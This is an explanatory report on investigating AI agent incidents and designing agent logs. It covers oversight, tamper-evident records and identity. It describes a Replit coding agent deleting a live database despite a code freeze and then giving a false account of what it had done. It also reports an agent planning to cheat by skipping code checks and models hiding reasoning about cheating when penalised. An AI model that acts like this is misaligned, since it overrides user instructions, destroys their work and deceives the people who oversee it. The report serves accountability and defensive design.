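Asking the agent what happened is quick, but its answers can be badly wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

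The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that none could be restored. He then found that the rollback worked, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes, so anyone could have checked the agent's claim.

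The agent's confession was unreliable too. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it had "destroyed months of work". But Lemkin had been working with the agent for only nine days, according to a Fast Company article excerpted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He also got the data back. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A person might apologize that way, but the phrase is not evidence of an internal state.

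Lemkin and Replit emphasized different causes. Lemkin said the agent had gone rogue and ignored his orders. Masad's remedies were changes to the product's design, including separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Both explanations can be right, because the agent broke an instruction and nothing in the product stopped it. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened.

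An explanation given after the event is new text the model generates in response to a question. If the session is still open, the model can draw on the log of what it did, but it can also fill gaps with plausible details. A question such as "why did you panic?" can lead to an answer that accepts the premise. The investigator should save the session before questioning the agent, ask neutral questions, and treat each answer as a lead to check against the logs.

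A reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working toward an answer, is better evidence because the part written before an action cannot be an excuse made up afterward. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

But a trace can omit what influenced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its answer, and a 2025 finding that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. A mention of a planted instruction in the trace is therefore good evidence that the instruction affected the run, but the absence of a mention is much weaker evidence that it had no effect. How often traces omit an influence depends on the model, so the 2023 result cannot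 be used to estimate the rate for an agent built in 2026. An investigator can measure the rate for that agent by running it again.

### Running the agent again

In a replay, the investigator gives the agent the recorded inputs again, changes one component, and counts how often the action recurs. The runs should use a copy of the database so that they can't do more damage. They also need the same model version, settings and tool results as the original, but the developer may have withdrawn that version. Even when these all match, the output may differ from run to run.

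Suppose one of the customer records contained a planted instruction telling AI agents to delete entries. The investigator runs the agent 20 times with that text and 20 times without it. The agent deletes the entries in 18 of the runs with the text and 2 of the runs without it. If the text made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in two million such experiments, so the text clearly makes this agent more likely to delete entries.

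The result is less direct evidence about the original run. Without the text, the agent deletes the entries in about 2 runs out of 20. So at most about 2 of the 18 deletions with the text would have happened without it, and the text caused at least 16, or 89 percent. Epidemiologists use similar arithmetic to estimate whether an exposure caused a particular patient's illness.

The 89 percent figure is uncertain because 20 runs is a small sample. The true deletion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent with the text and from 1 to 32 percent without it. In the least favorable case, with rates of 68 and 32 percent, the figure would fall to just over half.

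It also assumes that the planted text was among the original inputs, that the reruns matched the original conditions and, above all, that the agent carried out the original deletion. If the worker had typed the command in another window, the reruns would still give 18 and 2. Only the match between the tool call and the database log can connect the agent to the deletion. The reruns also don't show who planted the text or whether the agent should have had permission to delete anything.

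The same runs can test how reliable the reasoning trace is as evidence of what caused the deletion. If only 6 of the 18 traces from runs that ended in deletion mention the planted text, the lack of any mention in the original trace would be weak evidence that the text wasn't the cause.

A failure to reproduce the action is also weak evidence. If the agent deletes nothing in 20 reruns, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. An agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 runs would pass a 20-run test 98 percent of the time, yet a company running it 10,000 times a day should expect about ten such deletions. Investigators examine the original run because something went wrong in it, so they should expect to find a rare event.

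It is harder to work out which step in the middle of a run mattered. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses an invented four-step chain to show why. One step retrieves a value, and a later step follows it nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome depends equally on the value and the later step's action, and the other two steps don't affect it.

Rerunning the chain from the first step, which does nothing, also gives the retrieval a new random draw. That draw can change the outcome, so the useless step gets the same score as the retrieval. Mahale avoids this by reusing the original run's random draws for all later steps, and the useless steps then score zero.

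The retrieval can then also score zero. In about one run in ten, the later step does the opposite of what the retrieved value calls for. Changing the value then shifts the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel out. A zero score therefore does not prove that a step had no influence.

Two reasonable scoring rules can also pick different steps. One picks the point at which the outcome became settled, while the other picks the step whose own action made the most difference. They disagreed on 52 of 60 simulated runs. Mahale's results are calculations on a toy model, and the planned experiment on a real system has not taken place, so they show that these errors can occur but not how common they are. In the database case, one rule might pick the tool call that deleted the entries and the other the earlier step in which the agent read the planted record. Investigators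 should therefore state which rule their finding uses.

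## What an agent's log has to record

Several of the disputes described above remain open because one record was missing or unpublished: Kiro's tool calls at Amazon, the operator's messages to MJ Rathbun, and the session records from the espionage campaign. Before letting an agent act, an organization can reduce that risk by working out what questions an investigator would ask and which log entries would answer them.

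### From questions to fields

| An investigator's question | What the log should record |
|---|---|
| Which agent was it? | An ID for this run, the ID of any agent that started it, the model version and the version of the surrounding software |
| Could anyone run it again? | System prompt, settings, random seed, and the version of each tool |
| Whose authority did it act under? | The person or scheduled job that started it, the login it used, how it got that login, and what the login allowed |
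| What information did it have? | Every input in full: instructions, files, web pages and tool results |
| What did it try to do? | Each tool call with its exact arguments, whether or not the call ran |
| What happened? | The result or error, and the state of the affected system before and after |
| When? | The time and order of each event, and the clock's possible error |
| Who was in control? | Each change between running, waiting for approval, paused and stopped, and who or what caused it |
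| What did not go through? | Refusals by the model, a permission rule or a person; requests nobody answered; faults, including faults in the log itself |
| What did a person approve? | Exactly what the screen showed, who answered, what they answered, when, and which command the answer covered |

Most of these fields also appear in Ezell and colleagues' list of what developers should keep, although that list has no separate entry for approvals or changes of control. Several of the fields are easy to record badly.

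An agent's log has to record the model version. A request may give only a model's general name, leaving the provider's servers to choose the dated version that answers. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose separate fields for the model requested and the model used. Both work at JFrog, which sells software-security tools.

The log should record tool calls from the program that carries them out as well as from the model's output, because a faked call could pass for a real one if the log relied on the model's text alone. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach that found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

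A session's log can also miss earlier events. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that operates a web browser and keeps screenshots as its log. The screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session. Each session's log should therefore begin with the permissions and settings already in force, and who set them.

The log should include attempts that were blocked, because they may leave no trace in the system that the agent tried to change. Suppose a permission rule blocks three attempts to delete a database, and a fourth succeeds by another route. The database server's log may have an entry only for the fourth, but the agent's log should have all four. An investigator who sees all four is much less likely to call the deletion an accident.

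Mahale argues that, for replays, the log should preserve the run's random draws, which also help a reader interpret the zero scores described earlier. Even with a saved seed (the number that starts the random sequence), a replay may not match the original run exactly, because providers process requests in batches and the makeup of a batch can slightly change the calculation.

### One approved deletion, entry by entry

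Suppose a company keeps last year's orders in a database called orders_2025, which its accountants open once a month. A worker asks an agent to delete some old test databases. The command DROP DATABASE deletes a whole database.

| Entry | Time | Recorded by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Agent software | Run 17 starts for W, using W's database login. State: running |
| 2 | 14:02:11 | Agent software | W's instruction: "Delete the old test databases" |
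| 3 | 14:05:38 | Agent software | Agent proposes call 9: DROP DATABASE orders_2025. State: waiting for approval |
| 4 | 14:05:39 | Approval screen | Shows W "Delete an old test database?" The model wrote this summary. The command is behind a "Details" link |
| 5 | 14:05:45 | Approval screen | W clicks "Approve" without opening "Details". State: running |
| 6 | 14:05:46 | Agent software | Sends call 9, unchanged, to the database server |
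| 7 | 14:05:47 | Database server | Login W deletes orders_2025. Success |

The complete log shows that both the agent and W contributed. The agent chose the wrong database and described it wrongly, and W approved the deletion of a test database.

Without entry 4, which records what the screen showed, W looks solely responsible. The log would contain a command naming orders_2025, a pause for approval, and W's approval seven seconds later. Anyone reading it would assume that W had seen the command and agreed to it.

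Without entry 5, which records the person's answer, the log would show a question and then a deletion. The agent would look solely responsible, as if it had gone ahead without permission. A company without agent logging would have only entry 7, which doesn't show the agent's involvement, so W would appear to have typed the command.

These seven entries don't explain why the agent chose the wrong database. To find out, the investigator needs the database list that the agent read before proposing the call. If an employee had labeled orders_2025 "test data", the summary accurately reflected what the agent had read, and the label was part of the cause.

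Entry 4 has to preserve what W could see, because a phone may cut off text that a larger screen would show. The log should also store a hash of the command with the approval, so that an investigator can check that W approved the command that ran. In this case the hashes would match, because the command never changed and the summary was wrong from the start. A safer design would show the command itself, with a description that an ordinary program generates from it by fixed rules.

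### Why the log should run all the time

A crash triggers a car's event data recorder, but the invented run had no comparable event because the deletion succeeded and the database server reported no error. A recorder that saved the last few minutes only after a failure would therefore have saved nothing.

If the accountants notice the loss 12 days later, an agent making one call a minute around the clock will have made 17,280 more calls. A snapshot taken then would show what the agent was doing on the day of the complaint rather than when the loss occurred. The log therefore has to record changes as they happen, whether or not anything has gone wrong, as a DSSAD does with handovers in a car.

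If the log records the agent's full state at the start of each run and every change after that, the latest entry before any given moment gives the state at that moment. This works only if no entry is missing. A short entry at regular intervals, such as once a minute, would help distinguish an agent with no changes to record from a log that has stopped working.

Years before language-model agents came into wide use, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. Without it, they argued, investigators would struggle to find out why a robot had caused an accident.

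RoboTIPS, a British research project, developed the idea for use in social robots and used mock accidents to study how an investigation would work. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft open standard for the recorder. Winfield also helped write IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on transparency that covers the needs of accident investigators. No general law appears to require robots to have such a recorder.

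An incident recorder would be harder to build for an AI agent than for a robot. A single recorder inside a robot can receive data from all of its sensors and motors, but an agent's records may be split among the model's provider, the company that runs the agent and the owner of each tool.

### What the EU's law and draft standards would capture

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on August 2, 2026, but according to Mondaq, an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

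Mahale quotes the EU's explanation that the standards and national authorities needed to apply these duties were late. He also points out that people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions have had a right to an explanation since August 2, 2026, but the logging duty that could support one starts 16 months later.

Even when these articles apply, the logs they require won't reliably separate human from machine action. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for the logs: detecting risks, monitoring systems after sale and helping organizations oversee their use. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the log must identify the people who checked the result. An office agent that tidies databases would probably not count as high-risk.

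Two draft standards fill in some of the detail. Companies that follow a European standard can presume that they comply with the matching part of the law if the EU has formally cited the standard for this purpose. The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for formal comment in May 2026. CEN, the European standards body, plans to publish its *AI trustworthiness framework* on May 30, 2027, about six months before Article 12 applies to the first systems.

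The European draft defines an event as a change of state, including an expected change that does not occur. An unanswered approval request would therefore count as an event. The draft also bases the time a company must keep its logs on how long irreversible harm takes to come to light, which suits the 12-day delay in the invented case.

Its definition of traceability requires the log to let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating as the version sold and within its intended purpose. This is less useful here because a log could meet that requirement without showing whether a person or the agent chose a particular action. CEN is covering human oversight in a separate part, which was open for comment until October 7, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

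The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires a system to log events that its human or outside controllers cause, and gives a user's override as an example of an event type. It also has terms for taking, releasing and transferring control. A log that followed the draft could separate human from machine action, but the contents that VDE lists from it include user IDs only "where privacy permits" and do not include what an approver saw. The standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

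The draft uses "engagement of control" to mean that a controller, such as a person, has taken over part of the system. This could confuse an investigator who is used to cars, because a car's records use "engaged" to describe the automation. A log entry should name who or what took control, and of which function, rather than use "engaged" alone.

### Voluntary schemes

Other work on agent logs is voluntary. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, has an AI Security Verification Standard. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software logs a common format, now has conventions that cover AI. A May 2026 conference in Singapore led to a consensus report on AI safety research, with a companion report on managing agents. NIST started an initiative on agent standards in 2026.

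| Effort | What it would provide | Would it separate human from machine action? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's standard | Drafts tell testers to check that an approval request shows the complete action, without cutting anything off | Yes, if a company also logs the request and the answer |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Common names for the agent, the model and its tool calls, with the text of prompts and results as an optional extra | Partly. They mark an agent's calls, but the 2025 versions had no standard field for a person's approval |
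| Singapore companion report | A distinct identity for each agent, and logs of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning | Mostly. It ties each agent to whoever authorized it, but its list of log contents leaves out approvals |
| NIST's work | Guidance on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they may do | It could separate their logins, but it is not a list of log fields |

Kainan and Hershman's proposal is more detailed than most of these. It links each agent session to the software change it produced and would show which tool calls the agent made. Every record must name an "owner", the accountable user, but naming the human reviewers is optional, and they appear only as logins or email addresses. In the worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person.

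That summary record has no field for what the reviewer saw. Like the database log without entry 4, it always names a responsible person but may not show what that person had a chance to notice. Adding the approval screen to the session log would correct this, and the format allows extra fields.

### Storage

The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging can slow a system down. Logs take up little storage if they avoid repetition.

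Suppose an agent calls its model 200 times in a run, and each step adds 4 kilobytes of text. The software sends the whole conversation to the model on every call, so storing every input in full would take 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 80,400 kilobytes, or about 80 megabytes. Storing only the new text from each step would take 800 kilobytes, and an investigator could rebuild each input from the pieces.

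A company with 1,000 such runs a day would accumulate about 14.7 terabytes of logs in six months if it recorded full inputs, or 146 gigabytes if it recorded only new text. At an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $338 a month for full inputs or a little over $3 for new text only. If the agent works through a browser and the log keeps a half-megabyte picture at every step, the pictures would add about $420 a month.

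When a conversation gets long, some agent software replaces the older part of the model's input with a summary. An investigator who rebuilds the input from the original pieces would then wrongly conclude that the model still had the full text. The log must therefore record each replacement and the summary itself.

These figures exclude the cost of building the system and making its logs searchable, which may well exceed the cost of storage. Even so, storage cost is a poor reason to omit the text of an agent's inputs or of an approval screen.

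### Privacy and secrets

Privacy is a more serious objection. An agent that reads customer records copies them into its log, and a log of approvals also tracks how quickly employees work. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping the complete log but removing sensitive details from incident reports. They also suggest anonymized user IDs.

If a company anonymized an approver completely, nobody could ask that person what happened. It could instead log a code for each approver and keep the list matching codes to names elsewhere, under tighter control. Either way, the log should record whether a person, an agent or a scheduled job took each action. That field doesn't name anyone, so a company can keep it even where it has to delete user IDs.

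Tool calls can contain passwords and access keys, so a thief who gets the log may be able to enter the systems it describes. The logging software should remove these secrets before it writes the entry and mark where each one was. Otherwise, an investigator might mistake the gap for an empty argument and blame the agent for a badly formed command.

The software can replace each secret with a code computed from the secret and a separate key. The same password then always produces the same code, so an investigator who never learns the password can still see that two commands used the same login. A hash without a key would be less safe, because a thief could hash millions of common passwords and look for a match.

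### Approvals given without reading

An approval record is weak evidence of oversight if the approver paid little attention to the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". A worker who receives 120 requests an hour has at most 30 seconds for each. An attacker could also hide a harmful request among many harmless ones.

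A log can show these conditions if it records how long each request was on the screen and how many others the person had answered. Suppose W approved 118 of the 120 requests that hour, usually within two seconds. This would be good evidence that the approval step was not working as a check, and W's employer could have found the pattern in its log before the deletion. It would be weaker evidence about the request that mattered, which W looked at for six seconds.

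More logging won't make people read approval requests, but asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo would leave them more time for each one. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they can check afterward without approving every step. In the invented case, W could have seen the deletion of orders_2025 in a ledger that same afternoon, but this would have helped only if the company had a backup.

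## Proving that a log is complete and unaltered

Suppose the company in the orders_2025 example blames W for the deletion and produces its log as evidence. The log has no entry for the approval screen. W remembers reading on that screen that orders_2025 was an old test database, but the company says W is misremembering. Somebody may have removed the entry, or the software may never have written it, and W would need different evidence in each case.

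A log that could settle this needs four properties, and no single technique provides all of them:

| Property | What it means | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered an entry | A hash chain or Merkle tree, with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere |
| Complete | Every relevant event has an entry | A second record that somebody else writes, or a gateway that blocks unlogged actions |
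| Correctly timed | The times are right to within a known error | Timestamps from an outside service |
| Truthfully attributed | The person, agent or program named in an entry really did what it describes | Separate logins, signed delegation, attestation and hardware keys |

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes each log entry depend on the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that keeps the log on a different machine from the agent. Each entry has a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, calculated from those two values and the entry's content.

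Here is a hash chain for W's approval. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. A real SHA-256 hash, the usual kind, has 64.

| Row | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screen shows W "Delete an old test database?" | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | W clicks "Approve" | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Agent software sends DROP DATABASE orders_2025 | 7e09 | d2b5 |

Suppose someone at the company edits row 1 so that the screen appears to have shown the full command:

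1. Row 1's content now gives a different hash, say 58f3, which doesn't match the stored a41c.
2. The editor replaces a41c with 58f3 in row 1, but row 2 still lists the previous hash as a41c.
3. The editor corrects row 2. This changes row 2's own hash, so row 3 no longer matches.
4. The editor recalculates row 3. The chain is consistent again, but it no longer ends in d2b5.

The chain alone therefore exposes only careless edits. A thorough edit can be detected only if someone outside the editor's control has kept a copy of d2b5, a practice engineers call "anchoring".

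Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this by tampering with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last event because there is no later row to check it against. Only anchoring revealed a fork, a second version of the log that is consistent with itself. The fork test is closest to W's dispute, because a company that controls its log can recalculate every hash.

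### Merkle trees

To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the company has to supply every later row up to the anchored hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, is left. A change to any entry changes the root.

In a log of four entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of two hashes, one for entry 4 and one for entries 1 and 2 together. An auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash for entry 4, combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving one entry among 1,048,576 (2^20) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor never sees the other entries, which helps if they contain customer data.

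Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* uses these trees for public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. It also describes a short proof that a log's earlier entries haven't changed as new ones were added. Suppose W's union recorded the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The company supplies one more hash, covering entries 5 to 7. If the old root and this hash combine to give the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

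A company could still keep two versions of a log and show one to W and the other to a regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. W and the regulator could catch the company by comparing the roots they received.

The calculations add little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that their full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Those figures include plain logging, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the protection itself added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was signing a batch, but a production system could do the signing in the background. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a Merkle log for small devices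 that handled more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 megabytes of memory.

Protecting a log this way doesn't prevent a company from deleting personal data. The hashes in *aiAuthZ* don't cover the encrypted text, so a company can erase old text and still verify the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own decryption key, so an operator can show an auditor three events and keep the rest private.

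### Events that the log never contained

If the software never logged the approval screen, the hash chain links the proposed call directly to W's click and every hash still matches, so checking the hashes does not reveal the omission. A Merkle tree has the same limit because the software builds it only from entries that exist.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures and anchors can't show that a log is complete. In one possible history, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, but the claim "every email had permission" is true only in the first history, so someone who reads only the log can't tell whether the claim is true.

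Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed by experiment in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify even when the log is incomplete or false. They made a coding agent's software leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The software's own hash chain verified in all 28. They also reported that none of 16 agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. That finding rests on two AI models' reading of the source code, and it was not in the sample that human reviewers checked.

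Gaps can also be accidental. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the software rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program.

Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. In the same study, panels of three people judged records one at a time and flagged 37 percent of the altered ones and 10 percent of the unaltered ones. The AI reader that best told the two apart flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones.

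### Four ways to catch a missing entry

Sequence numbers reveal an entry that someone removed, because a log that jumps from entry 3 to entry 5 is missing entry 4. They reveal an entry that was never written only if something other than the log assigns the numbers. For example, if the approval screen numbers each request it displays, and the log jumps from request 40 to request 42, the log is missing request 41.

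The heartbeat, the short regular entry suggested earlier, is more useful if the software sends it to an outsider every minute with the latest sequence number and hash. The outsider then has an anchor for every minute, so the operator can rewrite at most the last minute of the log without detection. At 40 bytes each, a day of heartbeats takes up 58 kilobytes. Heartbeats don't prove that the log is complete, because the software can send every one on time and still skip events.

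An outside recorder can reveal events that an agent's log leaves out. Dai and colleagues placed one at the two points the agent's software can't avoid, where it recorded everything that passed between the software and the model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. They then compared this record with the agent's own log. Events that appeared only in the outside record had been omitted from the log, and entries that appeared only in the log had been invented or changed.

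In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it found SWE-agent's dropped calls in 15 of them. In an earlier test it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when using only the exceptions chosen beforehand. Most of those flags had the same harmless cause, and adding more exceptions reduced the 37 flags to one. A company should therefore expect to adjust the rules for its own log format before relying on them.

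The second recording point was necessary. In one experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of the model's traffic also contained the false pass. The witness's record of programs still contained the test's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. The study doesn't show how well the method works on an agent that runs for days, because its tasks lasted at most seven minutes.

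The strongest measure is to require a log entry before each action. The company could route the agent's commands through a gateway, a separate program that writes each command to the log and gets a signed receipt. The database server would refuse any deletion that arrived without a receipt. Certificate Transparency works toward a similar arrangement. An issuer can log a certificate before issuing it, and browsers would eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a log.

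This means the agent can't delete anything while the logging service is down. The log also needs a second entry for the result, since a logged command may fail. The gateway records only commands that pass through it, so if an administrator's login can still reach the database directly, a deletion can happen with no entry.

Zhao points out that a claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to support. A single email sent without permission disproves "a person approves every email", provided the record of permissions is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the records. A buyer who is offered "tamper-proof logs" should therefore ask which record is written by something other than the agent.

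### Proving when an entry existed

A timestamping service receives the hash of a log entry, adds the time and signs both. The signed receipt proves that the entry existed by that time, but the company could have written it earlier. If the software adds each receipt to the hash chain, the next entry must have been written after that receipt, because nobody could have predicted the service's signature. With a receipt every minute, the time of each entry is known to within a minute.

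The window establishes only when the software wrote the entry. Software could wait ten minutes after an event and then log it with a false time, and the receipts would not reveal the delay. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies such a timestamp, together with a signature and a Merkle log, to the record of a whole agent session.

### What remote attestation proves

Even a gateway is only as reliable as the software running on it. W might suspect that the company installed a version that leaves out approval screens. Remote attestation lets a machine give outsiders signed evidence of what it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standards document known as RFC 9334, describe three main roles:

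- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, in this case the gateway.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the hash of the approved software.
- The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The database server could refuse commands from a gateway that fails the check, and an expert in W's case could rely on the stored results.

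The machine builds up the evidence as it starts. Before running the startup program, code in read-only memory measures it, usually by computing a hash. The startup program does the same for the core of the operating system, which can then measure the gateway software. The hardware signs the measurements with a key it protects. The verifier includes a new random number in its request so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.

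A valid attestation result shows that a machine with a genuine key loaded particular versions of particular programs. It doesn't show that those programs work properly. An attested copy of SWE-agent would drop tool calls just as an ordinary copy does. It also doesn't show that the programs received true information, that nobody altered them after the measurement, or that every command went through them. The result also depends on the hardware, and someone with a stolen key could produce convincing false evidence.

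Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder can't prove that its log is complete, and they suggest an attested gateway as future work. With such a gateway, an outsider would have to trust the published software and the hardware instead of the operator's word that the recording was switched on. Kainan and Hershman describe TRACE v0.2, a draft that ties a model's identity and a measurement of the running software to a hash of the tool calls.

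A smaller protected component may be enough for some uses. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a protected memory that can only add entries slowed a group of cooperating servers by about 4 percent. The slowdown may differ for AI agents.

### Separate identities for the agent and the person

In the invented log, the database server recorded only "Login W". Any of the techniques described so far could have preserved that entry unaltered, but it would still have pointed to the wrong actor.

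Ordinary login systems encourage this confusion. OAuth, the common method for letting one program use an account on another service, gives the program a token, which works like a temporary pass. According to *AI Identity* (2026), using OAuth for agents without changes leads either to the agent reusing the person's token or to a permanent key with broad permissions. The problem is large, because machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*

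In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session. They explain that a system's name isn't enough, because any program can copy it into a request. A hash of the model isn't enough either, because all agents from the same release share it (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026).

The identifier has to be trustworthy. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration in transit, and the issuer's signature protects against forgery. Preventing someone from attaching a genuine identifier to a different agent requires a link between the identifier and the particular output or command. The recipient also has to trust the issuer, because a valid signature proves who signed the information but not that it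 is true.

Somebody then has to link the agent to a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a license plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. The person's name doesn't have to be public; a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for an investigation.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three tokens for recording who gave an agent its authority:

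- an ID token for the person, from the service that handles logins
- an ID token for the agent
- a delegation token, which the person signs, and which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires

If W's delegation token had allowed run 17 to delete only databases whose names begin with "test_", and only until 15:00, the database server would have refused to delete orders_2025 and would have logged that run 17 was acting for W. The server could not have enforced W's original instruction, "Delete the old test databases", because an agent has to interpret it. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate such instructions into exact rules, and that the person check the rules before they take effect.

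Authority is harder to trace when one agent hands work to another. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every server in a chain of agents verify the original person's identity. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a format for such chains. In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity center began a project on agent identity in 2026.

AIMS, a September 2026 working draft from the internet standards body IETF, requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes that its seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum while recording that run 17 asked to delete a database but not which one.

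### Approving one exact action with a hardware key

An agent that controls a worker's computer may be able to click "Approve" itself. A hardware security key makes this much harder. It is a small device that holds a secret signing key and can require a physical touch before it signs. Many follow a standard called FIDO, which uses attestation to show a website what kind of device is being used.

For W to approve one deletion, an approval server would send the key a hash of the exact command and a new random number. W would touch the key, which would sign both. The signature would be valid only for that command and that request, so the agent couldn't change the database name or reuse the approval.

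A touch on the key shows that somebody was physically present. It doesn't identify that person, although a fingerprint or PIN makes it more likely that it was W. It also doesn't show that the person understood the request. Many keys have no screen, so the person sees only what the computer displays. In the invented case, W would have read "Delete an old test database?", touched the key and produced a valid signature for deleting orders_2025.

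The server should therefore use a device the agent can't control to show W the rule-based description suggested earlier, and include a hash of the displayed text in what W signs. This would prove which text W's key approved, but not that W had read it.

It also matters who records the approval. In an example from Zhao, an agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation for an email to a press address, but the company's authorization server has no matching permission. The email violates the company's policy, under which only permissions on that server count. The AIMS draft likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

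Requiring a touch for every action would probably lead people to approve more actions without reading, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". Zhao's example policy lets a person approve several named documents for one recipient at once. W could similarly approve a list of databases with a single touch, as long as the screen showed every name.

### Who should hold the keys

If the company is a party to the dispute, it can't be the only one with the log's signing key or the only one with a copy of the latest hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare places to anchor a log:

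| Where the latest hash goes | Whom both sides must trust | Would it help W? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The company | No |
| Into a signed summary | Whoever holds the signing key | Only if an outsider holds the key |
| To a public transparency log | The log's operator | Yes, if both sides accept the operator |
| To a timestamping service | The service | Yes, if both sides accept the service |
| To a public blockchain | Nobody in particular, but the chain must keep working | Yes, without prior agreement |

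At projected prices, anchoring on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, with one anchor per 100 events. The company in the earlier storage example, whose agents made 200,000 calls a day, would pay about $4.60 a day. The same anchors on Ethereum's main chain would cost about 3,000 times as much. An employer and its staff can usually agree on a timestamping service in advance, so they have little need for a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents deal with each other and the companies have no such agreement.

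The outside records in Zhao's example come from the company's own identity and IT teams. These teams are independent of the team running the agent, which is enough for an internal audit but not for W's case, because they work for the company that W is in dispute with.

Only W should hold W's approval key. If the company can register a new key in W's name, it can approve actions as W, so an outsider should keep a dated list of W's keys. The two sides should agree on who the attestation verifier is, because a verifier that the company controls could approve altered software.

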